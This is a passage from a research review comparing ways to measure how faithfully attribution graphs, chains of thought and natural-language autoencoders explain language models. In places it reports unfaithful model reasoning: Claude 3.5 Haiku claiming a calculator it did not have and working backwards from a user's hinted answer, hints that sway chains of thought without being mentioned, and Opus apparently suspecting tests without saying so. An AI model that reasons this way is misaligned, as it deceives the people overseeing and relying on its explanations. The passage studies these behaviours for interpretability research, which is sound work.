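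Chains of thought contain backups too, since a model may state a result and later restate or rederive it. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes four ways of altering a single step, including deleting it, replacing it with filler and rewording it. The outcomes were highly correlated across all four, apparently because the model could recover the answer from other steps. Deletion and filler disturbed the model's later internal states more than rewording did, but this difference did not reveal distinct roles for different steps. The paper's main tests instead remove everything except a chosen set of steps and check whether those are enough.

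An influence can also be spread over many sentences. Macar and colleagues took chains of thought in which a hint had swayed the answer without being mentioned, and copied them sentence by sentence into a prompt without the hint. On the 40 questions they tested, the hinted answer usually became gradually more common as they copied more sentences. Deleting any one sentence would probably have little effect, although together the sentences carried much of the hint's influence.

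Backup paths are already active before the intervention, whereas self-repair begins only afterwards, when the model compensates for what was removed. Kamath and colleagues seem to have encountered self-repair in the "Aunt Sally" example, where other attention heads took over. Ameisen and colleagues note that previously inactive components could dampen the effect of switching off a feature. A graph built from active features would not predict this dampening.

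Self-repair is easy to see in text because a deleted idea often reappears a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea was absent from the whole chain, and counted how many attempts this took. Sentences about survival disappeared after about one to four attempts, while planning sentences took more. With ordinary resampling, all types of sentence in the blackmail chains seemed about equally important. Planning sentences stood out only after the researchers also removed the later repetitions.

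### The choice of replacement

To remove part of a neural network, researchers replace its value with zero, its average over many prompts, or its value on one other prompt. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller and colleagues (2024) measured how well a published circuit reproduces a model's behaviour when everything outside it is removed. The circuit scored lower with values from other prompts than with averages, but the difference was statistically significant only when they removed whole components rather than individual connections. The result also depended on how many prompts they averaged over. They warn that researchers using another method might have found a different circuit and so attributed a different algorithm to the model.

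The choice of intervention also matters for text. Besides resampling sentences, Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to a sentence and measured how this changed the model's predictions for each later sentence. The average correlation between the two methods was 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider this substantial, because resampling measures a sentence's total effect on a later one, while blocking attention is meant to isolate the direct effect. But the two methods could still give quite different answers about which earlier sentence a step depends on.

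### Choosing interventions that work

Researchers can also make an explanation look better by choosing which tests to run or report. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. They also changed groups of features together and mostly checked only whether other features went up or down. They acknowledge that this is coarse and that their graphs make far more detailed predictions.

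Their addition experiment shows that a single successful prediction can make a precise account look much better supported than it is. When they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6 in 36 + 59, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same reasoning, suppressing the feature for 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. The researchers report both results and advise readers not to take the first too seriously.

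Studies of text also involve choosing what to test. After trying 1,000 problems, Bogdan and colleagues selected 10 that their model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. This is a sensible way to find sentences that matter, because no sentence can make much difference to an answer that never varies. But it also means the results are weak evidence of how much sentences matter on typical problems. Macar and colleagues inserted their sentences at the five most influential points in each chain, but found similar results at random points.

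### What would count against an explanation

A large effect isn't enough to confirm an explanation if an unrelated change would have had the same effect. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, therefore proposes comparing every intervention with a control that resembles it as closely as possible but contains no information about the variable in question:

specific effect = effect of the intervention − effect of the control.

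In his experiments, adding a sentence in which an expert recommends a wrong answer made three models give that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often. He then asked whether a model uses the recommendation again when it later explains its answer. In the most promising case, he found a direction inside the model that accurately predicted the recommended option (R² = 0.95). Altering this direction had a larger effect on the explanation's next word than altering a random direction of similar geometry, which would normally count as strong evidence. But when he scrambled the labels and repeated the whole fitting procedure, the resulting direction still produced 61–76% of the effect. If the original effect were 0.30 and the scrambled one 0.21, only 0.09 would be specific to the recommendation.

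Attribution graphs allow a similar control. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares a labelled group of features with a random set that has the same number of features in each layer and is drawn from outside all the labelled groups. If suppressing the random set does as much damage as suppressing the labelled group, the experiment does not support the label.

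Eftekharizadeh also requires researchers to fix the layer and the analysis before they see the results, and to run the final test only once. They may not keep raising the strength of an intervention until the text changes. They also have to report the size of each change, because directions of equal length can produce changes of different sizes. His only successful test, in a fourth model, passed the comparison with its control, but the real and control interventions had changed the model by different amounts, so he doesn't treat the result as conclusive. Most of the published feature experiments would not meet these requirements, since Ameisen and colleagues chose both layers and strengths by looking at the effects.

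For a chain of thought, a suitable control might be an inserted passage of the same length and style that supports the model's original answer. RFEval excludes such passages because they can't show whether the model follows an opposing argument. But they could show how often inserting any outside text makes the reasoning inconsistent. Without that figure, it is hard to say how much of the 49.7% comes from how the models handle arguments and how much comes from the insertion itself.

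A failed test doesn't always refute the explanation. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that a claim is "not established" when an intervention does no better than its control, since the model might use the information at another layer or in another form. A more precise claim is easier to refute. If a graph predicts that suppressing a feature will halve the probability of an answer, and the probability doesn't move, the prediction is wrong. The feature may still have contributed to the original answer if a backup path took over, but then the graph left out that path.

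## Putting both unexplained remainders on a common scale

In an attribution graph with a replacement score of 0.61, 39% of the influence on the output traces back to error nodes. In the invented flu example, 21% of the effect of deleting the fever bypassed the chain of thought. The lower percentage doesn't show that the chain leaves less unexplained, because the two are shares of different things and no formula converts one into the other. The 39% is a share of the absolute path weights in a linear copy of the model on one prompt, while the 21% is a share of a change in probability between two prompts.

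Nobody appears to have published a measure that covers both attribution graphs and chains of thought. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) comes closest. It compares a model's own reasoning with lists of the parts of the input that most influenced its answer, and scores each by how much it helps a reader predict the model's other answers. But the lists come from altering the input, not from a replacement model.

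Researchers therefore have to build a common scale from metrics designed for other purposes. Four are plausible candidates: how much the output changes when only the proxy is available, how much of a causal effect bypasses the proxy, how much variance in the model's internal vectors the proxy leaves unexplained, and how much the proxy helps predict the model's behaviour on changed inputs.

### Output divergence against a baseline

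The simplest approach is to take away everything except the proxy and measure how far the output moves:

divergence ratio = KL(P‖Q_proxy) ÷ KL(P‖Q_baseline).

P is the original model's output distribution, Q_proxy is the distribution the proxy produces alone, and Q_baseline is a distribution produced without the proxy. A ratio of 0 means the proxy reproduces P, and 1 means it does no better than the baseline.

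For a replacement model, Q_proxy comes from running it without error terms. The baseline could be the original model with every MLP output set to its average. For a chain of thought, a second model reads the reasoning text without the question and predicts the answer, and the baseline could be how often each answer occurs in general. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| | KL, proxy alone | KL, baseline | Ratio |
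|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement model | 0.30 | 3.0 | 10% |
| Chain of thought | 0.50 | 2.0 | 25% |

Much of the replacement model's advantage comes from the difference in baselines. If the two swapped baselines, the ratios would be 15% and about 17%. A researcher can also lower a ratio by choosing a worse baseline. For example, deleting the MLP outputs would probably damage the model more than averaging them. If that raised the baseline divergence to 10, the same replacement model would score 3%.

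*Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) shows that a fair baseline can require careful design. The researchers looked for small sets of connections that reproduce a model's output and compared them with random sets of the same size. In a model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer, given a 100-token input, only about 3,100 of 5 million connections pass through an MLP. A purely random set would contain hardly any of these and would be easy to beat. The researchers therefore favoured MLPs when building the random sets and always kept the connections that carry the residual stream forward.

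The two rows in the table also cover different amounts of output. The replacement model's 0.30 concerns one token, while the 0.50 for the chain of thought concerns a whole answer. *When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on models that attend to only some of the earlier tokens, uses the standard rule for combining them:

KL(whole answer) = sum over tokens of the average KL at that token, given the tokens before it.

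If the answer is five tokens long, 0.50 is 0.10 per token, a third of the replacement model's figure. The ratio is still 25%, because the baseline of 2.0 covers the same five tokens, but it averages over several predictions, some as easy as finishing a word. A question with a one-token answer, such as A, B, C or D, would avoid this problem.

Neither ratio accounts for unexplained attention. If the replacement model uses attention patterns recorded from the original, they aren't counted as unexplained, however much of the answer they determine. If it computes new patterns, it uses the original's attention layers, which the features don't explain either. A chain of thought doesn't describe attention at all, but this doesn't worsen its ratio, which depends only on the predicted answer.

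A chain of thought can also score well by revealing the answer. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) calls an explanation "leaking" if a reader can predict the answer from the explanation alone. That same predictability lowers the ratio here. To correct for leakage, the paper separates leaking from non-leaking explanations, measures how much each group helps a reader who also has the question, and averages the two results. If 900 leaking explanations raise a reader's accuracy by 30 points and 100 others raise it by 2, the plain average is 27.2 points, but the adjusted score is 16. Deleting the final answer from a chain of thought may not prevent leakage, because the last few steps often contain the result.

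### Reading a divergence

A replacement model's divergence can depend on how researchers run the test. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes three ways. Researchers can replace all the MLPs and let errors build up from layer to layer, replace them all but let each transcoder read the original model's residual stream, or replace one MLP at a time. If the transcoders copied each MLP's computation exactly, the three results would be similar. A large gap between them is therefore evidence that the replacement model's method differs from the original model's.

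*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports how much replacement models of four sizes diverge from the original models and how often they agree with them on the most likely token. The smallest, for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, agreed with the original on 98.7% of tokens. The paper uses this to argue that a poor replacement was not why certain circuits were missing from that model. Ameisen and colleagues' replacement model agreed with its original on only 50% of prompts, but they had left out prompts where the original was confident, so comparing the two figures reveals little about which replacement is better.

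*When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough* gives two bounds that make a KL divergence easier to interpret. The probability of any outcome can differ between the two distributions by at most √(KL/2). The distributions must also agree on the most likely outcome if the KL is below m²/2, where m is the gap between that outcome's probability and the next highest. At a KL of 0.30, a probability could differ by as much as 39 percentage points, and agreement is guaranteed only if the gap is more than about 77 points. At 0.50, a probability could differ by as much as 50 points, and no gap is large enough to guarantee agreement.

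Kervadec and colleagues use the total variation distance rather than KL because differences among very unlikely tokens can dominate KL. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If the original gives a token a probability of 1% and the proxy gives it 0.0001%, that token adds 0.09 to the KL but only 0.005 to the total variation distance.

Their results also suggest that a proxy's score depends heavily on what counts as the output. In ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, about 0.1% of the connections were enough to recover the most likely token, but ten times as many recovered only 40–60% of the probability. A proxy could therefore account for a model's top choice almost completely and still miss much of the rest of the distribution.

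### Share of an effect outside the proxy

Another candidate extends the direct share from chains of thought to replacement models:

outside share = effect that bypasses the proxy ÷ total effect.

In the flu example, the researchers kept the chain of thought fixed while they changed the prompt. The equivalent for a replacement model is to keep the features fixed while changing the error terms. Researchers would record the features and error terms on both prompts, then run the features from the original prompt with the error terms from the changed one. They would have to replace the fever with text that has the same number of tokens, so that the two prompts line up.

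Suppose the full change lowers the probability of "flu" from 0.90 to 0.20, and changing only the error terms lowers it to 0.75. The outside share is then 0.15/0.70, or 21%, the same as for the chain of thought. These two percentages are much easier to compare than the original pair because they involve the same model, the same change and the same probability.

The measure still treats attention differently for the two proxies. Any influence that bypasses a chain of thought has to travel from the prompt to the answer through attention, so the measure counts it against the chain. In the replacement model, changes in where the model attends belong to neither the features nor the error terms. If researchers freeze the attention patterns, the calculation leaves out these changes and overstates how much the replacement model explains.

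An effect can also pass through a proxy that doesn't explain it. Macar and colleagues found that a chain of thought can carry a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. Such a chain could have an outside share of zero even though a reader would never learn about the hint. A mislabeled feature has the same problem. The outside share is therefore a lower limit on what a reader misses, and only for the change the researchers chose.

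### Variance left unexplained

The fraction of variance unexplained suits a replacement model, because researchers can compare the vectors it produces with the original model's. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder left 21.7% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. A chain of thought is text, so researchers must first convert it into vectors.

Using the model itself to convert the chain of thought into vectors makes the test trivial. A copy of the model that reads the same prompt and chain of thought produces exactly the same vectors, so the FVU is 0 however misleading the text is. Withholding the prompt makes the test harder, but the result then mostly reflects how much information the chain repeats from the prompt.

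*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) scores a different kind of text in this way. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a single vector from the residual stream in place of a token and writes a description of it. The reconstructor tries to recover the vector from the description alone. The score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 minus the FVU.

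In the first stage of training, Claude Opus 4.5 summarizes text passages, guessing what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each passage. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the vectors, and the reconstructor learns to produce the vectors from the summaries. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. In the second stage, the verbalizer gets a higher reward the closer the reconstructor's output is to the true vector, while the reconstructor keeps learning from the new descriptions. After this stage, the NLAs reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, which leaves 20–40% of the variance unexplained.

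That range is close to the transcoder's 21.7%, but the two figures measure different things. The transcoder reproduces what the MLPs in every layer add, while an NLA reproduces the residual stream at one layer, after the researchers scaled every vector to the same length. An NLA also describes what a vector contains, not how the model computed it.

### Testing the descriptions

The training objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues skipped the first stage in early experiments, some runs produced garbled text while the FVE kept rising. They therefore tested the finished descriptions in other ways.

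On five tasks with known answers, the descriptions became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly. For Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy on a classification task rose from 83% to 86%. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only a little, so the exact wording probably didn't contain much hidden information. But many specific claims were false, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. About 64% of claims about a passage's theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% about details.

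Opus 4.6 normally ends a couplet about someone grabbing a carrot with "rabbit". To change that ending, the researchers edited the description of the vector at the end of the first line, changing the rabbit to a mouse and altering related words. They then converted the original and edited descriptions to vectors and added the difference to the model's residual stream. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house", though the completions were often odd and the intervention worked only about half the time. Replacing the whole vector with the one reconstructed from the edited description had no effect.

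The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the intervention may simply have promoted that word. To avoid this problem in another experiment, the researchers told Opus in a system prompt that even numbers earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common than a random change did. However, the behaviour was sensitive to small details of the set-up, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

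NLAs may also reveal things that a chain of thought leaves out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one to check whether Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if any of the NLA's descriptions mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion. But on an evaluation about blackmail, the model voiced suspicion in more responses than they flagged, apparently because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage. They recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly the model suspects a test.

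### Identifying a vector without describing it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that successful reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to pick out the vector, which can be true even of a false description. If the verbalizer wrote "tea" for every passage about dogs, the reconstructor could learn that "tea" means dogs, and the FVE would be just as high. The paper compares this to chains of thought, where people also take a text produced alongside a process as a report on that process.

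*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. His descriptions identified the right vector among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear classifiers predicted a vector's category better than the descriptions did. Chalnev took the 95.7% mainly as a sign that the two models could communicate, not that the descriptions were good.

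*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) suggests two refinements. One subtracts the similarity that would arise by chance:

adjusted score = (similarity − chance) ÷ (1 − chance).

If a reconstruction has a similarity of 0.8 to the true vector and chance alone gives 0.5, the adjusted score is 0.6. The other refinement reverses one claim in the description and measures how much worse the reconstruction becomes. This shows which claims the reconstructor uses, but not whether they are true. The paper describes a case where the reconstruction depends on wording that makes a false claim.

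Tests with a known answer are more informative. For example, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) checks whether an NLA for Qwen3-8B can reveal which of nine languages the writer of an English essay speaks natively. The model may represent the writer's native language but has probably not learned to mention it.

### The Carthage experiments

Another group of researchers tested how much an NLA's descriptions depend on the summaries it first learns from. They trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. After the first stage of training, the verbalizer reliably ended its descriptions with this sentence. The sentence had disappeared less than an eighth of the way through the second stage.

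The researchers then asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves. This too mostly disappeared. By the end, only 2 of 1,000 descriptions mentioned Carthage, and neither expressed affection for it. Training for reconstruction removes a sentence that is the same for every vector, because it doesn't help the reconstructor tell the vectors apart and it takes up space in a description limited to 150 tokens.

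False statements that vary with the passage were much harder to remove. In a third experiment, Claude wrote summaries that were related to the passage but deliberately wrong. Another Claude model later judged which of the NLA's claims were true of the passage:

| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the first stage | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the first stage | 21% | 0.08% |
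| True claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs left 30% and 32% of the variance unexplained, although one produced about eleven times as many true claims as the other. With ordinary summaries, training for better reconstruction even made the claims less accurate.

Part of the explanation may be that both NLAs usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, because Claude did so even when it was trying to write false summaries. An NLA that learned only from the part of each summary about the last word still reached an FVE of 0.67. The rest of the description may add little to the reconstruction, in which case training does little to make it true.

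These experiments used one small, fairly old model and little training data. But the NLA for Opus 4.6 is consistent with their results, since it makes far more true claims even though its FVE of 0.61 is lower than that of either Qwen NLA. Unexplained variance is therefore a poor scale for any proxy made of text. A score based on reconstruction can identify irrelevant text, but it can't distinguish a true description from a false one that carries the same information.

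### Predicting behaviour on changed inputs

The remaining candidate tests whether a proxy helps someone predict what the model will do. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied this idea, called counterfactual simulatability, to explanations in ordinary text. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The researchers generated related questions, asked people what the explanation implied for each one, and calculated

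precision = predictions that match the model's answer ÷ all questions where the explanation implies an answer.

For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, precision was about 80% on questions with two possible answers, where guessing would give 50%. Explanations that people found more convincing were not more precise. As a check, the researchers made the models argue for answers they had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

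Precision has no baseline, so it includes questions that the reader could have predicted without the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measure the gain over a reader who sees the model's original answer but no explanation:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises accuracy from 75% to 82.5%, wrong predictions fall from 25% to 17.5%, so the gain is 30%. Subtracting the gain from 100% gives an unexplained remainder of 70%. This remainder has the same form as the divergence ratio, with wrong predictions in place of KL.

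Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two respects. Five other language models acted as readers. The models' explanations of their own answers gave a normalised gain of 11–37%, and the researchers reached the same conclusion using chains of thought instead. But 5–15% of explanations misled all five readers. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that it would not take active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

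Some of the remainder comes from randomness in the model, which no explanation could predict. Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B had almost the same gain, 35.6% and 34.9%. The highest possible gains, given how often each model changed its own answer, were 77.8% and 91.0%. Qwen's explanations therefore achieved about 46% of the possible gain and Gemma's about 38%.

### How much of the gain comes from the model

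An explanation can improve predictions of a model's behavior without coming from the model's computation. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the replacements still produced 88–95% of the original gain. The difference was consistent, which suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information about it that other models' explanations lack, but most of the gain came from information that any capable model could have supplied.

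Hong and Roth found a similar pattern with chains of thought. For each of 1,204 pairs of questions about the same passage, they gave GPT-5-mini a model's explanation for its answer to one question to help it predict the model's answer to the other. The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
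|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Influential evidence, reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential token | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

Llama's chains of thought also added an average of 18.2 points when the reader used them to predict the other two models. About three-quarters of their value was therefore not specific to Llama.

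In the results for influential evidence, the same method of finding influential input helped a lot or hardly at all, depending on whether the reader saw a whole sentence, a single token or a reworded version. Someone would also have to put an attribution graph into words, and its score could depend as much on the wording as on the graph.

A replacement model can avoid this by making the predictions itself. Suppose that a reader without any explanation correctly predicts the original model's answer on 70 of 100 changed prompts. With a chain of thought, the reader gets 79 right. A replacement model run on the same prompts gets 88 right. The gains are 9 and 18 prompts, or 30% and 60% of the 30 that the reader missed without an explanation. Both gains use the same baseline, prompts and target, so the comparison is fair in those respects.

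But the replacement model gets its result by running millions of features that no person could follow. Chen, Zhong and colleagues point out that a model's raw weights would predict its behaviour perfectly, though people can't use them as an explanation. To compare what people can learn from each proxy, a person has to make the predictions from both.

### The choice of reader and inputs

Whether an explanation appears to help can even depend on who reads it. *Would this change your answer?* studied unusual behaviour in open-ended conversations, with five language models as readers. The original explanations gave no benefit. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves better, the new explanations helped weak readers but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations contained confident predictions that were often wrong. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict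 Model Behavior?* (2026) used both people and language models as readers, which would show whether a result holds for the people an explanation is meant to help.

The choice of changed inputs matters as much. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write chains of thought that help a reader predict their answers. Training improved the score by about 35 points when the change was a hint like the Stanford professor's opinion, but by about 2 points when the changes were more general, such as asking about a different mixture or replacing "most" with "least". The training also did not carry over from hints that argue for an answer to hints that argue against one.

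The hints that Hase and Potts held back for testing changed the answers of one model, gpt-oss-120b, only 16% of the time, so a reader who always predicted no change would be right 84% of the time without learning anything. Hase and Potts therefore used the geometric mean of the share of real changes that the reader detected and the share of unchanged answers that it correctly predicted, which gives a reader who never predicts a change a score of 0.

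Simulatability works best when the possible answers are short and few. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model whose summaries include the key event. Someone who knows this can predict that the model's summary of an article about the Paris Olympics' opening ceremony will mention the ceremony, but can't predict its wording.

The test might also extend to changes inside the model. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe in words what such a change would do. For example, they replaced an internal vector from "Paris is the capital of" with one from "Rome is the capital of", and the explaining model had to say whether the output would change, and to what. Models learned to explain themselves better than other models learned to explain them,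 even when the other models were more capable. Researchers could ask the same questions of someone reading an attribution graph or a chain of thought. Readers of the chain would probably do worse, because it doesn't mention internal vectors, but this would be a real difference in what the two proxies explain, not an artefact of the scale.

### What a report on either proxy should state

A percentage for either proxy is hard to interpret without four pieces of information: its scope, the baseline, the interventions or changed inputs, and the spread across prompts. For the invented ratios of 10% and 25%, a usable report might include the following:

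| | Replacement model, 10% | Chain of thought, 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | all MLP layers, one output token, recorded attention patterns, no error terms | full reasoning text, whole answer, question withheld |
| Baseline | MLP outputs set to their averages, KL 3.0 | frequency of each answer, KL 2.0 |
| Changed inputs | none | none |
| Spread | worst tenth of prompts above 45% | worst tenth of prompts above 60% |

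The scope should include what the proxy was supposed to explain and which parts of the original model the test took as given. For a graph, this includes frozen attention and any pruned nodes. For a chain of thought, it includes whether the reader saw the question and whether the text came from the model's thinking or its answer to the user. The report should also name the metric instead of calling the result "faithfulness". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that training a model to do better on one measure of chain-of-thought faithfulness did not consistently improve its scores on others.

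Researchers should publish the baseline's value as well as the ratio, so that others can recalculate the ratio with a different baseline. If the proxy has a reader, the baseline includes the reader's identity and the reader's accuracy without the proxy.

The entry "none" for changed inputs means that the ratios measure only how well each proxy reproduces the original output, not whether it predicts what happens when something changes. Researchers who do make changes should report how they chose them. Hase and Potts, for instance, kept only general questions on which the model and the reader disagreed about the right answer. This makes the explanation matter more, but the resulting accuracy doesn't apply to ordinary questions.

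The spread matters most to people who rely on a proxy for a single decision. In Mayne and colleagues' results, the average normalised gain was 43% for predictions about diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas. An overall average of around 30% would understate the gain for diabetes and greatly overstate it for moral dilemmas. Reports should therefore break the results down by type of prompt and count the cases where readers did worse with the proxy than with no explanation.

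## Using replacement models to check chains of thought

Researchers can compare an attribution graph with a chain of thought for the same answer. If the two conflict, as they do over how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, at least one is wrong or incomplete. Agreement is harder to interpret because both can contain the same mistake.

### Three calculations by Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues compared graphs with three chains of thought from Haiku. In one, Haiku had to work out √0.64. The graph shows that Haiku got the digit 8 by computing the square root of 64, so the chain matches the computation.

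The other two problems required cos(23423), which Haiku can't compute directly. In one, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the graph contained no sign of a real calculation. The researchers call this "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for the truth. They add that Haiku may have done some computation that doesn't appear in the graph. For example, it could have favoured certain digits because the cosine of a random number is most often close to 1 or −1.

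In the third case, Haiku had to multiply cos(23423) by 5, and the user said they had got 4 by hand. Haiku's chain of thought gave the cosine as 0.8. In the graph, features for the user's 4 and for dividing by 5 lead to features for "4 / 5 → 0.8", which lead to features for saying "8". Haiku therefore seems to have worked backwards from the user's answer to the cosine, although its chain of thought presents the cosine as the starting point.

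The researchers then suppressed these groups of features in the original model. Suppressing "say 8" or "4 / 5 → 0.8" made responses beginning with 8 less likely, and suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the response away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer in the prompt, Haiku's chain on the cosine problem consistently ended at the new suggestion. On the square-root problem, Haiku always got 8 for the root and reached the correct answer, though with some second-guessing.

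The evidence for working backwards is stronger than the evidence about the calculator. The claim to have used a calculator is false regardless of the graph, which adds only the absence of a path that the method could have missed. For the suggested answer, the graph does contain a path, and changing the suggestion tests it without the replacement model. That test alone would show only that the result depends on the suggestion. The graph also indicates that the model divides the suggested answer by 5, so a suggestion of 3 should produce a cosine of about 0.6.

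Checking the number would not have exposed the problem. In radians, cos(23423) is about 0.755, so 0.8 is correct to one decimal place.

Lindsey and colleagues point out that they had a clear guess about these prompts beforehand, which an auditor often wouldn't have. The graph also doesn't show why Haiku used the hint, because the method takes the attention patterns as given.

The researchers also report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and the researchers say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. If the success rate were similar for chains of thought, checking a chain against a graph would give no clear result about three-quarters of the time.

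### Predicting wrong steps from their graphs

Reading graphs one at a time is slow, so Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues trained a program to classify them. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (ICLR 2026) describes the method, called Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV).

The researchers replaced each MLP in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a transcoder that has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active on a token. For each step in a chain of thought, they built an attribution graph at the step's last token, pruned it and reduced it to a list of numbers. Some of the numbers are overall statistics such as the number of active features and the model's confidence in its next token. Others describe the nodes, including how much influence comes from error nodes. The rest describe the graph's shape, such as how densely its nodes are connected. They then trained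 a classifier made of many small decision trees to predict from these numbers whether the step was correct.

The researchers tested CRV on Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen incorrect step as more likely to be an error than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gives 50%.

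| Task | Steps | Wrong steps | CRV | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 126,624 | 0.2% | 75.9% | 58.8% |
| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% | 92.5% | 76.5% |
| GSM8K | 8,737 | 6.6% | 70.2% | 62.6% |

CRV beats all the baselines on every task, including those that use the model's output probabilities and those that use its internal vectors. It would still be a poor alarm, because at the setting that catches 95% of wrong arithmetic steps, it also flags 37% of correct ones. In 10,000 steps, about 120 would be wrong. CRV would catch 114 of them but also flag some 3,660 correct steps, so only 3% of the flagged steps would be wrong. Zhao and colleagues present the method as a scientific instrument and think it requires too much computation for routine checking.

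The classifier transfers poorly between tasks. It scored 57.0% on GSM8K after training on arithmetic, and 44.4%, worse than guessing, after training on Boolean expressions. One classifier trained on all three tasks did about as well as the specialised ones on arithmetic and GSM8K, but dropped to 65.2% on Boolean expressions. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors leave different patterns in different kinds of reasoning.

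The shape of the graph contributes least to the score, although the paper describes these patterns as structural. On arithmetic, removing the numbers about shape lowered the score from 92.5% to 90.9%, while removing those about nodes lowered it to 88.3%.

The graph's position also matters. At the last token of a step, the mistake is already in the text, and the graph explains the model's prediction of what comes next. The classifier may be detecting the model's response to a mistake rather than the computation that caused it. Zhao and colleagues also tried graphs from the last token before each step. The score fell to 86.0% on arithmetic and 68.7% on Boolean expressions, and stayed at about 70% on GSM8K. These graphs can't reflect a mistake the model hasn't written yet, but they might reflect that a difficult step is coming.

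### Correcting a wrong step

In one example, Llama had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the other 7, and got 105. CRV flagged the multiplication, and Zhao and colleagues traced the warning to a very active feature in the last layer that they associated with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero and let the model write the step again, it added 7 to 14 and got the correct answer, 147. They also corrected a different error by strengthening a feature that had been too weak.

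The correction shows that the feature affects what the model writes, but not why the model multiplied too early. The feature is in the last layer, so switching it off does little more than lower the scores of the words it promotes. Suppressing the word "Multiply" directly might have had the same effect. Zhao and colleagues also say they ran their analysis in the model with transcoders, so the correction may not carry over to the original Llama.

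### Wrong steps and unfaithful steps

CRV learns from labels of correctness, which differs from faithfulness. The premature multiplication is wrong but appears faithful, since the written step is "Multiply 7 by the result" and the graph contains a strong multiplication feature. Haiku's cosine of 0.8 is nearly correct, but the account of where it came from is misleading. A perfect detector of wrong steps would flag the multiplication but probably not the cosine.

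Even labeling steps as correct or incorrect was hard. A larger Llama model labeled every step, and for the Boolean and arithmetic tasks a program also had to give the same label. On a sample of about 700 steps from those two tasks, the larger model's labels matched people's 84% of the time. But most steps are correct, so two sets of labels would often match by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most disagreements were about steps that came after a mistake, so the researchers discarded everything after the first wrong step in each chain.

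### A detector trained on human labels

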